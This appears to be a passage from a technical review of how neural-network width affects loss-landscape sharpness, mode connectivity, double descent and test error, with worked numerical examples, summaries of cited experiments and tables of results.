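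Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) prove in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this works in general. If the Hessian at a minimum of a ReLU network is non-zero, rescaling can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp, and in deeper networks it can make many eigenvalues large at once. Measuring sharpness by the worst loss within a fixed distance has the same problem. At $w=a=1$, the worst step of length 0.1 raises the loss to about 0.011, but at $w=0.1$, $a=10$, a step of the same length can switch the neuron off, which raises the loss to 0.5.

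Rescaling matters when we compare networks of different widths because the size of the weights usually changes as a network gets wider. Suppose we replace the single neuron with $H$ identical copies that together compute the same function. The table gives the sharpness for three ways of doing this.

| Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output multiplied by | Sharpness at width 1 | Sharpness at width 100 |
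|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | $1/H$ | 1 | 2 | 100.01 |
| $1/\sqrt H$ | $1/\sqrt H$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | $1/H$ | 2 | 0.02 |

Sharpness can therefore rise, stay the same or fall with width while the network computes the same function. The last row differs from the others only in that the network's output is multiplied by a fixed factor, as is common in theoretical work.

### Volume and random directions

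The third meaning of flatness can't distinguish between the minima of a ReLU network, because Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling gives the connected region of low loss around every minimum an infinite volume. In the single-neuron network, the loss is below 0.005 wherever $aw$ is between 0.9 and 1.1. For a given $w$, the outgoing weight $a$ can vary over a range of $0.2/w$, so the region between $w=1$ and $w=10$ has an area of $0.2\ln10\approx0.46$. Each further factor of ten in $w$ adds the same area, so the total area is infinite.

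Limiting the size of the weights would make these volumes finite, but we still couldn't compare them directly across widths. A wider network has more weights, so its weight space has more dimensions, and comparing a volume in it with one in a narrower network's space would be like comparing an area with a length.

One can instead move a fixed distance in a random direction and measure how much the loss rises. For a step of length $r$ in a network with $M$ weights, the average rise near a minimum is about

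$$\frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\nabla^2L)}{M},$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the eigenvalues. If quadrupling the width adds only zero eigenvalues and gives the network 16 times as many weights, the rise falls to a sixteenth, even though no large eigenvalue has changed. Ito and colleagues give much the same explanation for why random steps did so little harm to their wide networks.

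The best-known pictures of wide, flat minima also use random directions. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) first showed how misleading such pictures can be. They trained a nine-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with small and large batches, and plotted the loss along the straight line through the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked much flatter without weight decay, but the large-batch solution looked much flatter with it. The difference came from the size of the weights, because a step of fixed length disturbs small weights more than large ones. Weight size doesn't affect the output of these networks, because batch normalisation rescales it.

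Their remedy is filter normalisation. A filter is the set of incoming weights of one neuron or channel. They draw a random direction $d$ and rescale its part for each filter to the length of that filter in the trained network:

$$\tilde d_k=\|\theta_k\|\,\frac{d_k}{\|d_k\|}.$$

Here $\theta_k$ holds the trained weights of filter $k$, $d_k$ is the matching part of the random direction, and $\tilde d_k$ is that part after rescaling. Every filter then changes by the same percentage, and multiplying a filter's weights by a constant no longer changes the plot.

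Li and colleagues used this method on 56-layer ResNets with one, two, four and eight times the standard number of filters, with and without skip connections. They plotted the training loss around each solution over two random directions. The wider networks had flatter minima and broader regions that looked convex. Without skip connections, the standard network had a jagged surface with steep rises and many bends, and widening smoothed it. On the VGG network, ten random directions gave curves of nearly the same shape, so the plots don't depend much on which directions are chosen.

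These plots give stronger evidence about the narrow networks than about the wide ones. Li and colleagues explain that the curvature in such a plot is a weighted average of the curvatures in the full weight space. Negative curvature in the plot therefore proves that the full surface is not convex, but a plot that looks convex shows only that positive curvature dominates on average. To check for hidden negative curvature, they compared the most negative eigenvalue with the largest positive one across several of their plots, and found very little where the surface looked convex. They printed maps of this comparison for the standard ResNet-56, with and without skip connections, and for a DenseNet, but not for the widened networks.

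Filter normalisation doesn't remove the averaging effect either. The network in the second row of the table has a sharpness of 2 at every width. If each of its filters moves by a tenth of its length in a random direction, the loss rises by about $0.01/H$ on average, which is 0.01 at width 1 and 0.0001 at width 100. In a filter-normalised plot, the network would look a hundred times flatter at width 100 than at width 1, although it computes the same function and has the same largest eigenvalue at both widths. Some of the flattening in the ResNet plots may have the same cause. So although the plots are good evidence that random changes raise the loss less in wide networks, they are weak evidence that the steepest direction is less steep.

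### Sharpness follows the learning rate

Measuring the largest eigenvalue itself avoids this averaging, but the learning rate (the step size of training) has a strong influence on it. Suppose the weights are a distance $u$ from the bottom of a valley with curvature $h$. The slope there is $hu$, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to

$$u-\eta hu=(1-\eta h)\,u.$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and $h=150$, each step multiplies the distance by −0.5, so the weights jump from side to side but settle. With $h=250$, each step multiplies it by −1.5 and the jumps grow. Gradient descent can't settle in a valley sharper than $h=2/\eta$, which is 200 here.

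Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that sharpness usually rises to this limit during training. In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, or 2/200, the sharpness rose to 200 and then stayed at or just above it. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit of 300. They call this rise progressive sharpening and the state it leads to the edge of stability.

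A comparison of widths at one learning rate may therefore measure only the learning rate. If networks with 256 and 1,024 neurons per layer both reach the edge at $\eta=0.01$, both have a sharpness of about 200. Training the wider one at 0.02 would halve its sharpness, which someone could mistake for an effect of width. The digit networks of Sagun and colleagues have the same problem. All four had the same learning rate, so if they had reached the edge, their largest eigenvalues would have matched regardless of width.

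The limit also depends on the optimiser. With standard momentum of 0.9, it is $3.8/\eta$ instead of $2/\eta$. When each step uses a small batch of examples, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, and smaller batches lead to lower sharpness.

To remove the effect of the learning rate, Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient flow, which follows the slope continuously and has no stability limit. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons. At each width, they trained five networks from different random starts, again on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The highest sharpness during training was lower on average in wider networks. With standard starting weights, the decrease was clear up to a width of 512, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it continued from 512 to 1,024. Deeper networks and larger data sets led to more sharpening.

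This is the clearest evidence that width lowers the largest eigenvalue, but it concerns the eigenvalue's peak during training rather than its value at the solution. With cross-entropy, sharpness drops at the end of training because the network becomes confident. For two classes, the first part of the Hessian contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right class. This factor falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. If wider networks fit the data faster, they may look flatter after the same number of steps just because they are more confident.

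Gradient flow is also far from normal practice. In a VGG network trained with gradient flow on CIFAR-10, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so ordinary gradient descent would have needed a learning rate below 0.0009 to keep sharpness under the stability limit throughout. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness reaches this limit when standard networks are trained on CIFAR-10 at any reasonable learning rate.

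### How sharpness scales with width

Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the effect of width on sharpness depends on the parameterisation, which is the rule for how the starting weights, the output and the learning rate change with width. They divide the network's output by a number $\gamma$ and set the learning rate to $\eta=\eta_0\gamma^2$, where $\eta_0$ is the same at every width. The neural tangent parameterisation uses $\gamma=1$, and the hidden-layer features of very wide networks then hardly change during training. Maximal-update parameterisation, or μP, uses $\gamma=\sqrt H$ at width $H$, so the features keep changing however wide the network is.

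Noci and colleagues trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss. Under μP, the sharpness changed in nearly the same way during training at every width and settled close to $2/\eta_0$. Under the neural tangent parameterisation, the sharpness was lower in wider networks. Under standard parameterisation, the sharpness curves for different widths separated during training. They found consistent results with ResNets, vision transformers and the language model GPT-2.

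The reported sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of $\gamma^2\nabla^2L$, not of the Hessian itself. This is the natural quantity for studying stability, because the larger learning rate of a wide network under μP cancels the smaller curvature. But if the reported value stays the same as width grows under μP, where $\gamma^2=H$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian must halve whenever the width doubles. The last row of the earlier table shows the same effect, since its sharpness is $2/H$ and multiplying by $H$ gives 2 at every width. One could therefore call the wider networks much flatter, using the Hessian's eigenvalue, or equally sharp, using the rescaled one.

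For two-layer linear networks, Noci and colleagues explain why the value is the same across widths. If training with squared loss ends at the edge of stability, the sharpness $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\frac2{\eta_0}\;\le\;\lambda\;\le\;\frac2{\eta_0}+\frac{\eta_0\gamma^2\|w_*\|^2}{Hd},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $w_*$ the linear function to be learned. Under μP, $\gamma^2/H=1$, so width drops out. Under the neural tangent parameterisation, very wide networks keep roughly the sharpness they started with, because sharpening requires the features to change.

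Even under μP, some properties vary with width. The eigenvalues below the largest few settled at lower values in narrower networks, the opposite of what one would expect if widening flattened the minima. The point late in training at which sharpness starts to fall also depended on width. Training loss fell faster in wider networks even though their sharpness was the same, so lower sharpness can't be the reason.

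Gradient noise, like the learning rate, can hide an effect of width. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) studies deep linear networks trained with noisy gradients and steps too small for the edge of stability to matter. Such a network has infinitely many perfect solutions with different sharpness, but training always leads to solutions with the same Hessian eigenvalues. These depend on the depth, the data and the noise, but not on the width once the network is wide enough.

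For large language models, finding the Hessian's largest eigenvalue usually takes too much compute, so researchers use substitutes. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss, then divide 2 by that rate. If the loss first rises at a learning rate of 0.004, this "critical sharpness" is 500. Measuring it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic surface, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest one.

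In GPT-style models trained with the optimiser AdamW, Kalra and colleagues found that sharpness changed with the learning-rate schedule. It fell while the rate was raised at the start, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate was lowered at the end. They also measured critical sharpness at successive stages in the training of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, and found progressive sharpening there too. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses a different substitute for sharpness, based on small changes to the weights. This substitute closely followed the true sharpness in Pythia-14m, a model small enough for the two to be compared.

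Following one model through training doesn't show how width affects sharpness, but these results suggest that the edge of stability complicates comparisons between language models too. If a developer trains a larger model at a lower learning rate, the lower rate alone may make its solution sharper. Noci and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments are much smaller but give more direct evidence on width. They found no flattening under μP beyond the effect of $\gamma$.

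### Low-loss paths can have steep sides

Because the loss has so many flat directions, Sagun and colleagues suggested that solutions that seem to lie in separate basins may belong to one large, connected region. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,000 images, then continued training it with batches of 32. The second solution was about one percentage point more accurate, but the loss had no barrier along the straight line between the two. This is weak evidence about independently trained networks, since the second run started from the first one's solution. Draxler and colleagues found curved paths between independently trained networks with almost no barrier in training loss.

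A path with constant loss can still have sides that get steeper. In the single-neuron network, the loss is zero along the curve $aw=1$, but the sharpness rises from 2 to about 100 between $w=1$ and $w=10$. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found similar changes in steepness along the low-loss paths between trained networks, and found that these changes affect where noisy training goes.

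They explain the effect with a particle in a valley whose floor is level but whose width varies. The particle's height is $V(x,y)=\tfrac12g(y)x^2$, where $y$ is its position along the valley, $x$ its distance from the centre line and $g(y)$ the steepness of the sides. Random noise of strength $T$ keeps pushing the particle off the centre line, so that $x^2$ averages $T/g$. The slope of the sides then pushes it along the valley with an average force of

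$$-\tfrac12g'(y)\,\langle x^2\rangle=-\frac T2\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)}.$$

This is the force that a hill of height $\tfrac T2\ln g(y)$ would produce. (The paper's formula omits the factor ½, apparently by mistake.) The particle drifts towards the wider parts of the valley, although the floor is level. It spends time at each position in proportion to $1/\sqrt g$, so making the sides four times as steep halves the time it spends there. If the sides become four times as steep in ten directions, the time falls by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. Physicists call such a force entropic, and it disappears when there is no noise.

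In neural networks, the noise comes from computing each step on a small batch, and its strength is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Di Carlo and colleagues trained 16-layer wide ResNets with a width multiplier of 4× on CIFAR-10 and connected pairs of them using Draxler and colleagues' elastic-band search. The training loss along these paths was often lower than at the solutions, so there was no path barrier. But the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian both rose sharply away from the solutions. The leading eigenvalues, estimated from 1,024 training images, all rose together.

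They then started training from points on the path, with a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 16 images. After every 15 steps, they moved the network back to the nearest point on the path. The networks drifted back to the end of the path, and those that started further in took longer. Near the end, the networks even moved slightly uphill in loss. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as one would expect if noise causes it. It was also stronger with momentum or the optimiser Adam.

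The experiment shows a force along the path, but not how networks would behave if they moved freely. Without the repeated correction, the networks moved away from the path in other directions. The search also selects paths for low loss rather than low curvature, so a path with gentler sides might exist. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of paths could affect how generally the result applies.

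The learning rate strongly influences sharpness, so it could also explain the steeper sides. Di Carlo and colleagues reply that the curvature keeps rising along stretches where the loss is nearly constant. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the search lowers its learning rate in stages, so points added later have trained only at the lower rates. Their results on straight lines are more convincing, because the networks in the middle of such a line aren't trained.

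The researchers trained one ResNet-20 for some number of epochs, then made copies and continued training each with the examples in a different order. When the copies were split off early, there was a loss barrier on the straight line between them. As the split was made later, the barrier soon disappeared, but the curvature was still higher in the middle of the line than at its ends. A ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

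Rescaling is less of a problem here than in comparisons between widths, because the question is where training moves in its actual weight space. As Di Carlo and colleagues argue, the ordinary Hessian governs that movement, even if rescaling the network would change the Hessian.

These experiments don't test whether the effect depends on width, because the path experiments all use a width multiplier of 4× and the two ResNets differ in depth. Widening could weaken the force if it makes the curvature more even along the path, or strengthen it if more directions become steep in the middle. Measuring the curvature along paths at several widths, with the same ratio of learning rate to batch size, would help distinguish these possibilities, though the result could still depend on the parameterisation.

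## How does test error change with width?

Once a network is wide enough to fit its training data, widening it further usually lowers its test error. The error can peak near the interpolation threshold, which produces the double-descent curve introduced in the first section. Much of the fall after this peak seems to occur because wider networks vary less between training runs. The results below cover the test error or test loss of trained networks rather than barriers. The plain linear barrier between shallow networks also peaks near the threshold. In this section, $N$ is the number of weights, $P$ the number of training examples and $h$ the width.

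### Where the peak lies

Belkin and colleagues named double descent, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon to work by Opper about three decades before theirs. Double descent also occurs in linear models, which are easier to analyse.

Belkin and colleagues studied a two-layer network with $N$ hidden neurons. The neurons' incoming weights stay at random values, so training changes only the $N$ outgoing weights for each output. With 10,000 training images of digits, the test error peaked at $N=10{,}000$, where the network had no predictive ability. At that width, only one set of outgoing weights fits the training data exactly. With more neurons, infinitely many sets do, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest weights.

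A single training example shows why this helps. Suppose the target is 1 and the network has one neuron, which outputs 0.1. The outgoing weight must be 10 to fit the target, and an error of 0.2 in the target would change that weight by 2. Now add a neuron that outputs 1. The smallest outgoing weights that fit are about 0.1 and 0.99, and the same error changes them by only about 0.02 and 0.2. The larger network still fits the error exactly, but its outputs for other inputs change much less.

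In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the peak in test error in modern networks of many widths. They used ResNet-18s with up to 64 channels in the first layers (the standard width), five-layer convolutional networks, and transformers that translate text. They trained the image classifiers for up to 4,000 passes through the data or 500,000 steps, without weight decay except where noted in the paper. The peaks they found were at the interpolation threshold.

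| Task | Network and optimiser | Wrong training labels | Peak as width grows? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, SGD | None | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, SGD | 10% or 20% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, Adam | None | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Adam | None | No, only a plateau |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Adam | 5% to 20% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, Adam | None to 20% | Yes |
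| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional, SGD | None | Yes |
| Translation | Transformer, Adam | None | Yes, in test loss |

The threshold also depends on the training procedure and the data. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches about zero training error. They expect unusual behaviour when this number is close to $P$. Longer training raises the complexity, so a wide network can pass through the peak during a single run. Wrong labels, more examples and data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images) make the data harder to fit, and each moved the peak to wider networks. A transformer near the threshold can therefore get worse with more data. For some model sizes, test loss was higher after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000.

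### What shrinks the peak

Wrong labels make the peak higher because a network that can barely fit the data must distort its function to fit the wrong labels. The peak also appears without them on CIFAR-100 and in translation. Nakkiran and colleagues think the underlying cause is a mismatch between the data and the functions the network can easily represent, and that wrong labels just increase it.

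Regularisation can hide the peak by preventing an exact fit. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in networks whose neurons square their inputs, the peak emerges as regularisation weakens. But a moderate amount may not be enough to hide it, since Nakkiran and colleagues still found a peak in convolutional networks trained on noisy labels with a weight decay of 0.0005. When they kept the width of a ResNet-18 fixed and varied the weight decay, the test error followed a similar double-descent curve.

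Stopping training at the point of lowest test error usually removes the peak, because training ends before the network fits the wrong labels. But ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 still had a peak with this early stopping, even when all the labels were correct.

### The comparison with jamming

Loose grains become rigid when they are packed so densely that they can't avoid touching, a change physicists call jamming. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2018) compares a network's training loss with the energy of ellipses that repel one another. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2018) uses the comparison to study test error.

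Each training example imposes a constraint on the network, much as each grain needs space. Spigler and colleagues use two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and the loss

$$L=\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\tfrac12\max\big(0,\,1-y_if(x_i)\big)^2.$$

An example adds nothing to this loss once the network's output for it has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Training can meet this condition for every example only if the number of weights is above a critical value $N^*$.

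They estimate $N^*$ by asking when training could get stuck. Suppose it ends at a minimum with $m$ unmet constraints. As in the previous section, the Hessian has two parts. The part built from the slopes of the outputs has no negative eigenvalues and at most $m$ positive ones. The part built from their curvatures has $N$ eigenvalues, about half of them negative in ReLU networks. At such a minimum, the first part has to outweigh the negative curvature of the second in every direction, which requires $m\ge N/2$. Since $m$ can't exceed $P$, a network with more than $2P$ weights has no minimum with unmet constraints.

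The limit is weaker for ReLU networks because their loss surface has creases where a neuron switches on or off, and a crease can hold the weights in place like the bottom of a V. Spigler and colleagues found creases along 21% to 25% of directions, which lowers the requirement to about $m\ge N/4$ and raises the limit to $N^*\le4P$. This argument relies on measured shares of eigenvalues and creases, so it is not a proof. In their experiments, $N^*$ grew in proportion to $P$ when the labels were random. For real digits, $N^*$ was much smaller and grew more slowly than $P$, so the rule of about one weight per target is only rough.

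They then trained networks with five hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones. As the networks grew, test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at $N^*$, and then slowly fell again. The final test error was much higher than the lowest test error reached during training only near $N^*$, and early stopping removed the peak.

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, attribute the peak in test error to the size of the network's output. A network just above the threshold $N^*$ can separate the classes only by a margin that is tiny relative to its typical output. They assume that this relative margin grows in proportion to $N-N^*$. Training must enlarge the output until the actual margin reaches 1, so the output's size grows like $1/(N-N^*)$ near the threshold. Their measurements agree with this, except very close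 to $N^*$, where training would have to run for much longer.

A large output can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every output by the same positive number doesn't change any predicted label. The boundary between the classes must also vary more from run to run.

### Why test error falls beyond the peak

For wider networks, Geiger and colleagues relate test error to random differences between runs. They start from the neural tangent kernel,

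$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_k}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_k},$$

which gives the effect of a training step on example $x'$ on the output for $x$. It adds up contributions from randomly initialised neurons, so its random variation shrinks like the error of an opinion poll, in proportion to $h^{-1/2}$. Since $N$ grows roughly as $h^2$ in a deep network, this is the same as $N^{-1/4}$. The kernel controls training in very wide networks, and the trained function $f_N$ should therefore vary by a similar amount around its average over runs, $\bar f_N$:

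$$\|f_N-\bar f_N\|\sim N^{-1/4}.$$

This variation shifts the boundary between the classes. If the average boundary is close to the best possible one, small shifts in either direction raise the test error by an amount proportional to their square, as with small steps from the bottom of a bowl. The excess test error, compared with an infinitely wide network, should then shrink as

$$\epsilon_N-\epsilon_\infty\sim N^{-1/2}\sim\frac1h.$$

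Doubling the width should therefore reduce the variation between runs by about 29% and the excess test error by half.

Geiger and colleagues tested this on networks with five hidden layers, trained to tell odd digits from even ones. They used 10,000 images, each reduced to ten numbers. The test error of wide networks agreed with

$$\epsilon_N=0.054+6.4\,N^{-1/2}-49\,N^{-3/4},$$

where the last term is a correction that matters less as $N$ grows. The table applies this formula to four widths, with $N=4h^2+11h$ weights.

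| Width | Weights | Excess test error (points) | Fall from the row above |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 41,100 | 1.46 | |
| 200 | 162,200 | 0.98 | 33% |
| 400 | 644,400 | 0.58 | 41% |
| 800 | 2,568,800 | 0.32 | 44% |

The excess does not quite halve at these widths because the correction is still large. The exponents are also less certain than they appear in the formula, because Geiger and colleagues fixed them in advance and fitted only the other constants. When they let the exponent vary, the gap in test error between single networks and their average shrank as $N^{-0.42}$, or by about 44% for each doubling of width.

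### Averaging several networks

If variation between runs causes the excess error, averaging the outputs of several narrow networks should remove it without widening them. Geiger and colleagues trained 20 networks at each size and averaged their outputs. On the digits, the test error of the average was almost flat beyond the threshold, so averaging 20 networks of moderate size worked about as well as averaging 20 much larger ones. Most of the gain from width in this experiment therefore came from lower variance.

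Averaging networks also requires fewer weights than widening one. The excess error due to variation falls as $1/k$ when averaging $k$ networks, and as $1/h$ when increasing the width $h$ of a single network. By these rules, averaging 20 networks of width $h$ should match one network of width $20h$, with about a twentieth as many weights in total.

On CIFAR-10, averaging did even better. Single convolutional networks with 40 to 64 channels classified between 67% and 72% of the test images correctly. The average of 20 networks with 64 channels reached 80.7%, while a single network with 1,280 channels reached about 77.5%. The two would have tied if wider networks differed only in having lower variance, so the widest networks may also have learned a slightly worse average function. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this is because the kernel changes more during training in narrower networks,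 which lets them adapt their features to the data.

Averaging also reduces the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues combined five ResNet-18s' predictions for each image by voting and found that this helped most near the threshold. But each network had its own random set of wrong labels, so the vote cancelled some of the label noise as well as the variation from random starts.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. They also sampled networks with a method that adds noise to every step and favours small weights. With 20% of the labels replaced by random ones, the same for every network, the test loss of individual ordinary networks had the usual peak as width increased. The test loss of the sampled networks' averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

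When all the labels were randomised, the best possible prediction gave each class a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.303. At a width near the threshold, ordinary networks had an average test loss of 8.659 because they made confident predictions about random labels. The averaged predictions of the sampled networks had a loss of 2.303. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of averaging, since the added noise and the preference for small weights could also stop the sampled networks from fitting the random labels.

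Averaging ordinary networks is a cleaner test, but it gave a weaker result. With 20% random labels, test error stopped rising between two widths near the threshold only when at least 32 networks were averaged. With fully random labels, test loss still rose in that range when 16 networks were averaged.

### Networks that learn features

Lower variance can't explain every benefit of width. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) use the term "variance-limited scaling" for how the test loss changes with width when the data are fixed and the width is very large. They too predict that the gap between the test loss and its infinite-width value shrinks in proportion to $1/h$. Their measurements agreed closely with this prediction, but they used only about 100 training examples and widths far above 100.

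They think real networks are closer to what they call resolution-limited scaling, where data are plentiful but the network is too small to capture all their detail. Extra weights let the network divide the data into smaller regions and fit each one separately. If the data vary in ten independent directions, halving the length of the regions in every direction takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as many weights, or about 32 times the width. How quickly the loss falls therefore depends on how many directions the data vary in. Extra width helps here by letting the network represent more detail, which averaging several small networks would not do.

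Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of width in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, using μP, the parameterisation that lets very wide networks keep learning features. In most of their experiments, networks trained on each example only once, so they could not memorise the data and their training loss was close to their loss on new examples. Beyond a certain width, networks had nearly the same loss and gave nearly the same outputs for individual test examples. For an easy task with 5 million small images, 128 channels were enough to reach this point, while ImageNet needed about 512 channels and a language model trained on Wikipedia text needed a width of about 4,000.

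Narrower networks fell behind wider ones as training continued. Even an average of narrow networks had a higher loss than a single wide network, so the narrow networks shared an error, which Vyas and colleagues call the bias of narrower width. On ImageNet and the Wikipedia text, the loss fell with width as a power law. The exponent depended on the task and was clearly different from 1, the value that variance-limited scaling predicts.

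They trace part of this bias to the order in which networks learn. The eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel are patterns of output across the inputs, and training fits patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. The eigenvalues were nearly the same at every width, but in narrower networks more of the task lay in patterns with small eigenvalues.

This seems to contradict the experiments of Geiger and colleagues, in which averages of narrow networks matched or beat wide ones, but the two groups trained their networks very differently. Geiger and colleagues reused a small data set until the networks fitted it, which makes variation between runs important, and their theory describes wide networks whose features hardly change. Vyas and colleagues used fresh data and kept the features changing at every width. When they reused 50,000 images with half the labels wrong, variance became much larger,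 and some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones.

### When more width stops helping

Once the outputs are nearly the same at every width, further widening can improve test error very little. It can also raise test error if the training settings don't suit the wider network. In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026), the test error of digit classifiers with one hidden layer fell as width grew from about 50 to 1,000, then rose. Networks with 4,000 to 8,000 neurons still fitted the training data but had very large test errors. Training with a learning rate of 0.01 for 4,000 passes brought the error back down, so the original settings had caused the rise. A similar experiment in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) found that test error fell steadily with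 width past the threshold, and fell faster when there were more training images.

Language models rarely reach the threshold. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how their loss changes with size. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.64 bits per weight, and finds that double descent begins when the information in the training data exceeds this capacity. The median given earlier for large models was 210 tokens per weight. Even if each token contained only one bit that the model couldn't predict, that much data would hold almost 60 times as much information as the model could store.

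Variance-limited scaling also assumes a fixed amount of data, but developers have usually increased data and model size together. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore describes this kind of scaling as having limited relevance, and gives exponents of roughly −1/10 to −1/20 for language models. With an exponent of −1/10, increasing scale tenfold lowers the loss by about 21%.

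This may be changing, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, and developers may have to reuse their data more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies the extreme case of unlimited computing power but a fixed data set, such as 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, larger models and more passes over the data eventually led to overfitting, so the loss on new text rose. With about 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss fell steadily as the number of weights grew, and averaging several models lowered it further. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that randomly masking parts of the input adds to the benefit of strong weight decay. It also finds that the Chinchilla law, the standard formula for predicting a language model's loss from its size and data, fits poorly when data are scarce and computing power is plentiful.

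## Do low barriers and flat minima predict low test error?

Networks with low barriers and flat minima have low test error in some comparisons and high test error in others. When their test error is low, another difference between the networks, such as the task, the learning rate or the width, could often explain both the geometry and the error. Studies that keep the width fixed give mixed results.

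### Barriers across tasks and architectures

Entezari and colleagues found that the plain linear barrier and the test error rise together in shallow networks. The table shows this for a fully connected network with one hidden layer, and also includes results for VGG-16. The barriers are measured on training data, apparently as error rates, so every number is a fraction between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Fully connected, barrier | Fully connected, test error | VGG-16, barrier | VGG-16, test error |
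|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| SVHN | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

The shallow convolutional network had a lower barrier and a lower test error than the fully connected one on all four datasets. The two networks and four datasets give eight combinations, which can be compared in 28 pairs. In 27 of these pairs, the combination with the higher barrier also had the higher test error.

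VGG-16 doesn't fit this pattern. On MNIST its barrier is 0.90, about as high as a barrier in error can be with ten classes, yet it misclassifies only 0.7% of the test images. On every dataset, switching from the fully connected network to VGG-16 raises the barrier and lowers the test error. ResNet-18 has nearly the same barriers and test errors as VGG-16.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of width, which was 1,024 in both shallow networks. Task difficulty could explain the pattern, because networks make more mistakes on harder tasks and also need more neurons before the barrier starts to fall. When Entezari and colleagues widened ResNet-18, the barrier stayed high at every width they tested, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error in this architecture falls as width increases past the interpolation threshold.

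### Barcodes and test accuracy

The learning-rate comparison by Barannikov and colleagues, described earlier, used small ResNets of a single size, so width can't explain the result. The networks trained at a tiny constant rate had higher saddles in training loss and lower test accuracy than those whose rate started higher and gradually fell. They averaged 72.7% on CIFAR-10 and 90.0% on SVHN, compared with 80.6% and 94.2% for the other networks.

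Barannikov and colleagues suggest that one could therefore choose between models by their barcodes, without test data. But each dataset provides only two groups to compare, and the difference between the groups doesn't show that networks with longer bars do worse within a group. The learning rate could also affect the saddles and the accuracy separately. The explanation they cite for the difference in accuracy is that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns different kinds of pattern, which doesn't involve barriers.

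Barannikov and colleagues also compared networks of different depths. A 110-layer network without skip connections had the longest bars and the highest test error. Such a network is hard to train, which could cause both the long bars and the high error. They claim a link between bars and test error only "in certain situations".

### Connectivity, flatness and similarity measured together

Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues ran the fullest test of barriers and flatness together in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021). They trained thousands of networks, varying the width, the amount of data, the share of wrong labels and the noise in training. In the main experiment, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at many combinations of width and batch size, five times each. They then measured three properties.

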